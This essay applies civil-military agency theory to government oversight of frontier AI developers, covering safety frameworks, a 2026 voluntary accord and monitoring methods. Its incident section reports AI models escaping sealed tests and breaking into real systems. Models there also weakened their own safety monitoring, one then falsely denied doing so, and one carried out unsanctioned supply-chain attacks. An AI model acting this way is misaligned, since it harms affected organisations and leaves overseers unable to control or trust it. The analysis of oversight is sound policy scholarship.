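Researchers have a stronger sense of corporate identity than their lack of institutions would suggest. They have protested against military contracts, written open letters asking for more whistleblower protection, and asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own employer. The Brookings commentary calls them society's first and last line of defense, and suggests they demand seats on company boards or formal councils to advise executives.

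AI developers' most successful collective action gives some reason to doubt that they can police themselves as a profession. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff had used their power against the board, whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its investors. Employees have had less success when raising safety concerns. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff who warned about the cybersecurity of its models months before one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

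Of the three marks of a profession, frontier AI developers are weakest on responsibility to a client other than shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. That is more than most companies promise. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public cannot sue even when the company's failure to meet it harms them.

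AI development could still become a profession. Huntington dated the military profession from 1808, when Prussia, after losing badly to Napoleon, opened its officer corps to people with education and talent rather than noble birth. American states took much of the nineteenth century to settle on licensing doctors. Established companies could use a licence for AI researchers to keep newcomers out, and a licensing exam would be hard to write because the field changes so fast. Even doctors don't govern themselves entirely. In Britain, lay people now hold half the seats on the council of the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors. AI developers have no such licence today, so a government that gives them professional autonomy can't rely on the threat of losing one to restrain them.

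### Rules the companies write for themselves

Developers' most important rules for themselves are their safety frameworks, which include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests new models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model comes close to having them. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them. Neither company needs the consent of anyone outside it.

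Both companies have loosened their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to announce any such change publicly and check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released the first model that needed to meet that standard.

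Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic would now consider delaying if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised more public reporting on risk. Its executives argued that stopping alone would not help anyone if less careful rivals carried on.

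That may be true, and a company that announces a change is behaving better than one that quietly ignores its policy. But the pause mattered most in the situation that led Anthropic to drop it, when caution had become a disadvantage. An officer can't announce that he will follow the laws of war only as long as the other side does. Companies do still restrain themselves. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026, but nobody outside the company could have counted on it to do so.

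California has made these frameworks somewhat harder to ignore. Since January 2026 its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company may still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a modest sum for companies of this size. The law is still partly self-regulation, because the company writes the rule that the state enforces. A developer therefore has less to fear if its framework is vague than if it is precise. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

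The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is a different kind of rule, because it mainly binds the company's models. Anthropic uses it to train the versions of Claude it offers to the general public. It sets out the character and priorities Anthropic wants Claude to have, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic can revise the text whenever it likes and expects to. It has also acknowledged that some of its specialized models do not fully fit the constitution.

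Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, but gives Anthropic's official processes the final say when the people overseeing Claude disagree about safety. Anthropic bases this on its current legal responsibility for Claude and claims no special wisdom. Even a model that followed the constitution perfectly would be under its maker's control, which would not by itself put the maker under the control of elected officials.

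### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump was describing what he thought the companies were already doing, though later coverage treated the phrase as a request.

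*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

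This is a sensible design, and banks and large public companies use something similar, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcement. He said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, sees a balance between regulation and the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia is skeptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures.

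The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies choose their own auditors and write their own standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

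Leading AI developers have repeatedly made safety pledges. According to ABC News, they promised the Biden administration that they would share details of their models with the government and follow its testing guidelines. In December 2026, several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the principles' aim as "human-centric" development. Doctors, by contrast, take one oath, and a medical board can hold them to it.

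The proposal closest to Huntington's idea of a profession is a standards body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one in a July 2026 essay, and *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the companies' talks back to that essay. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three had first wanted federal oversight, then reportedly planned their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

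Top AI companies have discussed creating a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA sets exams, inspects firms and can bar people from the industry, providing much of the professional oversight that AI development lacks. It can do so because federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Without a similar law, an AI version would depend on developers choosing to join. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed out, the new body could not expel it, and Meta could go on releasing models as before.

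## When does an expert agent depart from what it was asked to do?

Huntington counted on professional pride to keep officers obedient. Peter Feaver, in a 1998 article and then in *Armed Servants* (2003), assumes that officers have aims of their own. According to his agency theory, whether they act on those aims depends on how far the aims differ from those of officials, and on whether officers expect officials to catch and punish them. The theory can apply to AI developers even if AI development isn't a profession, but it requires that someone has asked the developer for something. In AI policy, it is often unclear whether anyone has.

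### Working and shirking

In Feaver's terms, an agent who diligently does what the principal wants is "working", and one who does something else, or does it in another way, is "shirking". Even a general who stays up all night perfecting a plan is shirking if the president did not want it. Owens's examples of shirking include foot-dragging and leaking to the press to undercut a policy. Officers can also shirk when they give advice, by exaggerating the dangers of a mission they want to avoid or the number of troops it would take. A president will struggle to tell an inflated estimate from an honest one.

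*Agency Theory* lists the tests that Feaver used. Some are about whether the military is doing what civilians asked, in the way they asked, and whether it is competent and trying as hard as it should. Others are about who is in charge. Civilians should make the key decisions in substance as well as in name, and choose which decisions to leave to officers. Officers should avoid weakening civilian authority in the long run, even if they carry out every order. A general could therefore win the war the president asked for and still have shirked, if he got his way by hiding the alternatives.

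Disobedience counts as shirking even when it turns out well. Feaver preferred "foolish working" (obeying unwise orders) to "enlightened shirking" (disobeying them with good results). This preference follows from the view that civilians have a right to be wrong.

Feaver treated incompetence as a form of shirking from the start. Swain's *About Face* (2014) reports that his 1998 definition covered incompetence, insolence, and conduct that limits what civilians can decide later. This makes sense for the president, who is no better off with an army that can't do the job than with one that won't. But inability and unwillingness need different remedies. The threat of punishment affects only what people can choose to do, so Feaver's account of deterrence is mainly about willingness.

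### What each side weighs

The theory treats civilian control as a game with five steps:

1. Officials decide what they want and how much of it to delegate.
2. They choose how closely to monitor the military.
3. The military works or shirks, based on what it expects to happen next.
4. If the military shirks, officials may or may not find out.
5. If they find out, they decide whether to punish it.

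Feaver's main addition to principal-agent models was to treat punishment as uncertain. Earlier models, many about employers and employees, generally assumed that an agent who was caught would be punished. But a president may hesitate to punish a general who is more popular than he is. Officers also have a moral standing that politicians lack, because they have agreed to risk their lives for the country.

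Feaver thought officers wanted three things. They want policies that don't risk their lives needlessly and that give them overwhelming superiority in battle. They want honor, which usually discourages shirking. They also want autonomy, so officials can reward a well-behaved military by offering to supervise it less closely. Officials have few other rewards to offer because armies have no real equivalent of profit. Developers seek profit, which gives officials another way to reward them but also gives developers another reason to shirk.

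Officials also have to choose whom to trust. Feaver thought it at least plausible that the personality suited to winning battles makes for a bad subordinate, which could make it hard for a president to choose generals. Companies competing to supply a government with AI all have a reason to seem more careful than they are, and officials who know little about the work will find it hard to tell which ones are careful.

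### A worked case

Suppose officials ask a developer to test a model for eight weeks before release, and the developer could earn an extra $10 million by stopping early without telling anyone. Call this gain *G*. Let *d* be the chance that officials find out, *q* the chance that they punish the developer once they have found out, and *P* what the punishment would cost it. The developer's expected punishment is *d* × *q* × *P*, and it shirks if *G* is larger. (Feaver's formal model is more detailed, and these letters are not his notation.)

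| Situation, in millions of dollars | *d* | *q* | *P* | *d* × *q* × *P* | Developer with *G* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60 | 6 | Shirks |
| Close monitoring | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60 | 12 | Works |
| Close monitoring by a government that depends on the developer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60 | 4.8 | Shirks |

Close monitoring deters shirking in the second row but not in the third, even though the inspectors are just as good. The government in the third row needs the developer's models, perhaps because its own agencies depend on them, so it usually doesn't punish the shirking it finds. To deter the developer by monitoring alone, it would have to catch shirking more than five times in six.

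A larger punishment would help, but only if it is large compared with the gain. Even if California were certain to detect and punish a breach of its transparency law, a single maximum fine of $1 million would not deter a company that stood to gain $10 million. The company might still comply for fear of a scandal, so *P* should also include the harm a scandal would do to it.

These numbers are invented. A real company would not know *d* or *q* and would have to guess them from how officials had treated other companies. One well-known punishment can therefore change the behavior of agents who had no part in the offense.

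### The Cold War and the 1990s

Feaver thought Harry Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur had this effect. MacArthur was a popular hero who had openly challenged the president's conduct of the Korean War, and Truman was unpopular. According to Swain, nearly all the major army field commanders shared MacArthur's resentment of Truman's aims in Korea. If a weak president could fire MacArthur, other generals who challenged him could expect the same.

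Owens reports that Feaver found a wide gap between what civilians and officers wanted during the Cold War. The military nevertheless worked rather than shirked, because civilians could monitor it closely without much difficulty, and officers expected them to punish shirking. This case corresponds to the second row of the table.

In the 1990s, civilians still monitored closely, but the military often shirked. Feaver argued that monitoring had become even easier, while the gap in preferences had widened and officers feared punishment less. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff much more powerful, and Colin Powell, who held the post when Bill Clinton took office, was popular and good at politics. Clinton had an uneasy relationship with the military and was in a poor position to discipline it. Powell publicly opposed Clinton's plan to let gay people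 serve openly, and Clinton settled for a compromise. The third row of the table has the same result, since officials watch closely but seem unlikely to act on what they see.

This account fits both periods but calls for caution. Nobody can directly measure what generals expected, and it is easy to assume they did not fear punishment just because they misbehaved. Observers also disagree about how closely civilians were watching. Owens accepts much of Feaver's argument but writes that there was practically no civilian oversight of the military in the Clinton years. If that is right, the 1990s belong in the first row, and closer monitoring might have been enough to fix the problem. Swain expects, but does not test, that shirking is more common under Republican presidents than under Democrats, which fits poorly with Feaver's emphasis on Clinton.

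### Officials who accuse the wrong company

The worked case assumes that officials never accuse a developer that did what they asked. That assumption is doubtful when officials understand the work poorly. An inspector who can't tell a weak safety test from an unusual one will miss some bad tests and object to some good ones.

The following extension of the worked case is not part of Feaver's theory or a published result. Let *f* be the chance that officials wrongly accuse a developer that complied. If they punish false accusations as often as true ones, a compliant developer expects to lose *f* × *q* × *P*. A shirking developer expects to lose *d* × *q* × *P*. Only the difference between the two gives it a reason to comply, so it shirks if

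*G* > (*d* − *f*) × *q* × *P*.

With close monitoring, *d* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.5. If *f* is 0.2 and *P* is still 60, a shirking developer expects to lose 12 and a compliant one expects to lose 6. The deterrent is the difference, 6, which is the same as under light monitoring, so the developer shirks.

Officials could try harsher penalties, but *P* would have to rise above 100. Even a developer that complied would then expect to lose more than $10 million, and it might stop working with the government instead. If *f* were as high as *d*, no penalty would work, because complying would not make punishment any less likely.

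A fair hearing would help more. Suppose an expert appeals body clears four of every five wrongly accused developers but lets every justified punishment stand. A compliant developer would then expect to lose only 1.2, and the deterrent would rise to 10.8, enough to make the developer work without a larger penalty. But the appeals body would need much of the technical knowledge that the inspectors lacked.

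Economists have studied the same basic problem in contracts. In a toy example from Zhu (2019), a bad signal can follow either high or low effort, though it is more likely after low effort. Zhu finds that extra monitoring sometimes reduces the agent's effort. This can happen when the new information is only weakly related to effort, because the principal and agent may then agree on a contract that limits punishment. Similarly, a government that is unsure of its tests might promise not to penalize developers based on the results.

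### Do officers calculate?

Jeff Donnithorne objects that this makes officers sound too calculating. In *Four Guardians* (2018), he calls the American armed services "principled agents", each with its own beliefs about its purpose and how to fight. When a policy is ambiguous, he argues in *Principled Agents*, each service interprets it through its own culture. On this view, an admiral and an army general might carry out the same vague instruction differently even if both are trying to follow it.

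Jim Golby, an army strategist who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, lists Donnithorne's main criticisms of Feaver. Donnithorne argues that Feaver does not separate the period when officers advise on a policy from the period when they carry it out. He also argues that Feaver asks only whether the military complies, when it is more useful to ask how, and that Feaver treats the military as one agent, although it consists of several services that want different things.

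Pauline Shanks Kaurin's book *On Obedience* treats obedience as a virtue that depends on professional values and on ideas of the common good. According to the Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing On Obedience* (2020), this is an implied criticism of Feaver for sorting all conduct into working or shirking.

Feaver would reply to the point about principle that his theory already includes honor among the things officers want. If, in the worked case, stopping the tests early would embarrass the developer's staff as much as losing $5 million, *G* falls from 10 to 5, and even light monitoring, with a deterrent of 6, is enough. But a theorist could explain any behavior this way, by deciding afterwards how much honor the agent must have had. To avoid this, the theorist would need to know what agents believe before seeing what they do.

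Donnithorne's portraits of the services could provide that knowledge, and Golby thinks they are the best part of the book. But he finds that its two case studies, on the creation of a rapid deployment force and the passage of the Goldwater-Nichols Act, illustrate the theory without really testing it. The act greatly reduced the power of the separate services, and the book has no cases from after it took effect, so it can't show whether service culture still mattered as much. Golby also points out that senior officers do sometimes want to avoid missions they think unwise, and that an officer can act on a bad principle.

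Donnithorne is most convincing about what happens before anyone gives an order. Officers who advise on a policy are also bargaining over "implementation slack", his term for how closely civilians will supervise them and how much freedom they will have in carrying it out. Feaver himself moved in this direction. *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver, 2006) argued that as technology lets presidents watch operations more closely, officers who feel they are losing autonomy will bargain more over the resources the president commits.

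The September accord gives AI developers wide discretion, since they write the standards and choose the auditors themselves. A company with instructions this loose has little need to shirk. It may also sincerely believe that releasing a model quickly is good for the world, and interpret a vague promise about safety to fit that belief. Tougher penalties might not solve this problem, because the company would think it was already doing what officials asked.

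### Can a company shirk a request?

A company that signed the September accord and quietly failed to do what it promised would be shirking in Feaver's sense, even though it would break no law, but a company that never signed can ignore the accord without shirking. Maurer (2026), in *Defining the Civil-Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law and Practice*, similarly distinguishes criminal disobedience by officers from the breach of a norm. Both threaten civilian authority, but for different reasons and with very different consequences.

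Vague promises are harder to judge. A company that agreed only to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting can hold none and still say it aimed to. Donnithorne would say this policy has low coherence, meaning it is unclear, inconsistent or infeasible. He asks whether it is fair to accuse an agent of shirking when it fails to do something impossible. It does not seem fair if the agent said at the time that the task was impossible, as Anthropic did in June about sorting its customers by nationality. But an agent that knows more than its principal can falsely claim that a task is impossible, and an official may not be able to tell.

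An agent can also depart from its principal's wishes when those wishes change and the agent's behavior does not. Swain writes that the Federal Trade Commission became more aggressive in protecting consumers during the 1970s. The congressional subcommittee that oversaw it then gained new members who favored business, and the commission's budget was cut in 1979. Developers face the same risk whenever a new president takes office.

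Feaver's tests of who is in charge are more useful here than his tests of whether the agent did the job. Officials can't choose which decisions to leave to a developer if they don't know there is anything to decide. A developer that hides a serious incident therefore undermines their authority, even if nobody told it to report one. Hiding such an incident is probably the clearest way to shirk under a voluntary system.

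The model requires the developer to be the officials' agent in some sense. Feaver limited his theory to countries where the military already accepts civilian authority, including the authority to punish it. Developers accept that they must obey the law but have never agreed to a general duty to do what governments want.

### Unable or unwilling: the incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI models broke into real computer systems, mostly during tests. Developers instruct their models, so here the developer was a principal as well as an agent, and its models had departed from what it wanted. A government could reasonably blame a company for failing to control its models, just as it could blame a general for failing to control his troops, but it matters whether the company knew what its models were doing.

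| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | Whom the developer told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | Over several days, before July 21 | Reportedly about a week late | The public, on July 21 |
| OpenAI model enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Some time between June 18 and September 10 | The Australian government, on September 10 |
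| Three intrusions by Anthropic models | The earliest in April | July 24 | Its testing partner and the affected organizations from July 27, then the public on July 30 |
| Fourth intrusion by an Anthropic model | January | August | The affected parties, then the public in September |

By October 16, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In the best-known case, the models escaped from a sealed test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted. If they are right, OpenAI could not have warned anyone in time. But a company that chooses not to look for problems, or ignores staff who warn of them, as OpenAI reportedly did, will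 later be unable to report them. Officials could reasonably treat that choice as shirking.

OpenAI's later disclosures look more like inability. ABC News reported that on October 20 the company described two cases in which models had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One model then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. A company that intends to keep its promise of internal controls might still fail if its models can interfere with them.

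The Medicare breach is the hardest to judge. An OpenAI research model entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later. The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). On July 24, five weeks after the model entered the portal, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had not yet told the government about the Medicare breach.

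Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that disclosure of the Medicare breach had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed. Hollingworth (2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*) also reported possible breaches of three other government systems. The public heard about the Medicare breach roughly two weeks after Services Australia did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

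Whether OpenAI was unwilling or unable to tell Australia sooner depends on when it found out. If it knew in June, it withheld the information from the Australian government for most of the summer. If it discovered the breach in early September, it reported it fairly quickly but had failed for months to notice what its own model had done. Australia had not delegated anything to OpenAI in either case, so "shirking" is an awkward term for what happened. Albanese's complaint was closer to that of a third party objecting to an intrusion by something OpenAI was responsible for controlling.

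Anthropic's dates are clearer because it published them. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it explains that OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to check its own records. It began on July 23, stopped its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found all three intrusions by the next day. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests, had left them connected. Neither Anthropic, Irregular, nor the two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic reports telling those two organizations, Irregular, and the operators of a software registry that one model had misused, but does not mention telling any government.

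Anthropic disclosed the intrusions quickly once it knew about them. But it had held records of the earliest one since April and could have found them sooner if it had looked, since finding all three took about a day. The company later acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had generally reviewed only a sample of the records after the fact.

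The fourth intrusion is better evidence of real inability. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records in July but overlooked a set that also involved internet access. It came across those records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. Further experiments suggested that the models had discounted good evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their task. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment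 this severe. Officials who relied on the July report would have concluded that the main remedy was to disconnect the tests from the internet. Anthropic published the correction voluntarily and has given METR wide access to its records and staff.

Government testers can have the same kind of accident. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because a public body reported the incident, the disclosure did not depend on the developer's willingness to look for it.

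For Anthropic's own four cases it did. In the terms of the worked case, *d* was close to zero until the company searched its records, and publishing what it found raised *d* to one. If governments heavily punish intrusions that developers report themselves, a developer that suspects a problem has good reason not to search, but if they never punish such intrusions, developers have less reason to prevent them. Penalties for failing to search or for reporting late would avoid some of this difficulty, but officials would then need to establish when the company knew.

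## How can officials check work they cannot judge?

A developer is more likely to do what officials ask if they have a good chance of catching it when it doesn't. Officials can improve that chance without learning to build models, by using three methods that civilians have long used on soldiers. They can inspect some of the work themselves, wait for other people to complain about it, or listen to experts who disagree with one another.

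### Police patrols and fire alarms

The names for the first two methods come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which is about how Congress supervises federal agencies. Critics had complained that Congress neglected this duty. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics were looking for only one kind of supervision.

In police-patrol monitoring, the overseer looks for violations on its own initiative by examining a sample of the agency's work. It reads documents, commissions studies or holds hearings, and hopes these inspections will also discourage violations it doesn't see. In fire-alarm monitoring, the overseer makes rules that give citizens and interest groups information about the agency's decisions and a way to challenge them, then waits for complaints.

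McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress had good reasons to prefer fire alarms, which rely on outside complaints, to patrols. Patrols spend much of their time on work that nobody objects to, and they can easily miss violations because they check only a sample. With fire alarms, the people who complain do most of the looking. Members of Congress also win more gratitude by solving a constituent's problem than by finding one that nobody had noticed. But Congress does a great deal of oversight that no complaint has prompted, so the preference can't be as strong as the theory implies.

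Patrols catch only the violations that inspectors can recognize. A congressional aide who visits a shipyard can see that a submarine is late but probably can't tell whether its welds are sound. Fire alarms seem to require much less expertise from officials, because other people spot the violations. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) analyzes this kind of oversight, in which a principal knows less than the agency she oversees and takes her cues from the media, interest groups and constituents.

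Officials who rely on "fire alarms," or complaints from outside an agency, still have to decide which ones to believe. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that the people who sound them are by definition affected by the agency's decisions, so their reports are not necessarily credible. Someone also has to be close enough to the problem to notice it. A farmer knows when an agency has refused him a permit, but no constituent could have complained about the air defense warning center that lacked reliable emergency power in 1982, and no customer can tell that an AI developer ran a weak safety test.

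Civilians monitor the armed forces partly for this reason. In 1983 Congress created an independent weapons-testing office inside the Pentagon because the services had been testing weapons they wanted to buy. Such monitoring depends on political support, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025.

### Believing people who may be lying

An official who can't judge the work may still be able to judge whether to trust the person describing it. In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) work out when this is possible. In their model, delegation leaves a principal worse off only if the agent wants something different from what she wants and she knows too little to reject a bad proposal. She could become an expert, but that might take years in a field like tax policy or military strategy. Otherwise she has to rely on what the agent or a third party tells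 her, and either may deceive her.

She can still learn something from an informant who meets at least one of four conditions:

- The informant has done something costly that she can observe.
- The informant would pay a penalty for lying.
- The informant wants the same outcomes as she does.
- The informant expects someone to check the claim.

Each condition lets the principal use what she knows about the informant's incentives instead of knowledge of the subject. In one of Lupia and McCubbins's examples, an informant would pay a $10 penalty for lying and gets $11 if the principal rejects a proposal, $19 if she accepts proposal X, and $24 if she accepts proposal Y. Suppose both proposals are bad for her. Falsely praising X would earn the informant an extra $8 but cost $10, so the informant tells the truth about X. Falsely praising Y would earn an extra $13, so the informant lies. A principal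 who knows these payoffs can infer that a praised proposal must be Y and reject it without understanding either one.

An official could reason in the same way about an auditor. An audit firm with hundreds of clients would risk losing all of them by lying for one developer. A firm whose only client is that developer has much less to lose by lying, and might lose all its business by telling the truth. Officials would therefore want to know who else employs the auditors that developers are choosing for themselves under the September accord.

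Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. (OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares.) An official who knew nothing about AI could infer from his refusal that he badly wanted to be free to speak.

Bawn adds that interest groups usually hold more extreme views than either Congress or the agency, and that Congress usually knows which way each group leans. Congress is more certain about what the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association want from air quality rules than about what the current rules achieve. Knowing a group's leaning helps officials decide how seriously to take its alarm. If a group that wants to stop all AI development warns about a new model, officials learn little, because they expected the group to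 object. They would learn much more if the same warning came from one of the company's investors.

These conditions work well against liars but less well against people who are sincerely mistaken. Kokotajlo's sacrifice showed that he believed what he was saying, but it didn't show that he was right. Anthropic may have believed the explanation it gave in July 2026 for why its models had broken into real systems, but it corrected that explanation in September. Of the four conditions, only checking catches honest errors, and it requires someone who knows how to check.

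### Setting experts against each other

Civilians who can't judge an admiral's claim can ask an air force general about it. *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services* (Huntington, 1961) questions the view, common in the 1950s, that rivalry between the armed services was wasteful and bad for civilian control. Between the world wars, a service in a political fight was usually fighting civilians, as when the Army clashed with educational, labor and religious groups over military training for students. After 1945 the services fought one another more, which gave civilians competing advice and military allies whichever side they chose.

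One such dispute was over the "missile gap". In 1961 Air Force intelligence thought the Soviet Union already had a large force of long-range missiles, while Army and Navy intelligence thought it had only a few. Each estimate suited the budget of the service that made it, because the Air Force operated most of America's long-range bombers and missiles and the other two competed with it for money. A president could tell from the disagreement that the large number was doubtful, but not which number was right. Satellite photographs settled the matter later that year in favor of the low estimates.

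In *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, Wood (2026) also looks to competition between the services, because he thinks closer oversight has a mixed record at best. But competition helps officials only if the rivals gain by exposing one another, and the services share an interest in a larger defense budget. In the 1960s, Robert McNamara used disagreements among the service chiefs to make decisions himself, so they learned to settle their differences first and bring him a united position.

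AI developers have similar reasons to unite. They compete for customers, but strict testing would slow all of them down, and a company has little reason to publicize a rival's fault if its own models share it. But in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results, which included criticisms of both. Both companies had agreed to the exercise, so it is weak evidence of how either would treat a rival that had not agreed.

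Shared blind spots are harder to fix than shared interests. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems during tests, and neither company noticed at the time. The two companies' researchers read the same papers, use similar methods and often move from one company to the other. If they all make the same mistake, asking for a second opinion won't reveal it to an official. Rivalry still helped a little, since Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure.

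A government's own testers can be better rivals because they have no models to sell. In September 2026 a British government body contradicted a developer, or seemed to. OpenAI had reported that its GPT-6 Astra model was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of what it was authorized to do. The UK's AI Security Institute then found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.)

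Both findings could be right, because the tests differed. A model may behave better overall but worse in one kind of situation. To know whether the new model is safer, an official has to judge which test is closer to how people will use it, and that takes some expertise.

Officials may also defer to one side for reasons that have little to do with information. *Principals with Agency* (Friend and Weiner 2022) examines disagreements between civilians and the US military over special operations, cyber operations and nuclear forces. It argues that how information reaches civilians does not fully explain when they defer. If so, a second opinion will not help an official who has already decided to trust the first.

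### What the US government can see

The main federal arrangement for examining models before release is an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and that the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up this process:

1. The agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and set a threshold.
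2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, decides.
3. If the model crosses it, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

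The 30-day period ends with the model's release to partners, so the public may get it even later. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Trump's team withdrew that draft on May 21, after he reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies in their competition with China.

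The order rules out any mandatory license or permit for releasing a model, and the government has no veto. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that developers keep control over when they release. Arnold & Porter found nothing in the order about what happens to a developer that does not take part. But the government reportedly lifted its June order to Anthropic after the company agreed, among other things, to give the government early access to future models. Other developers may reasonably wonder how voluntary the arrangement is.

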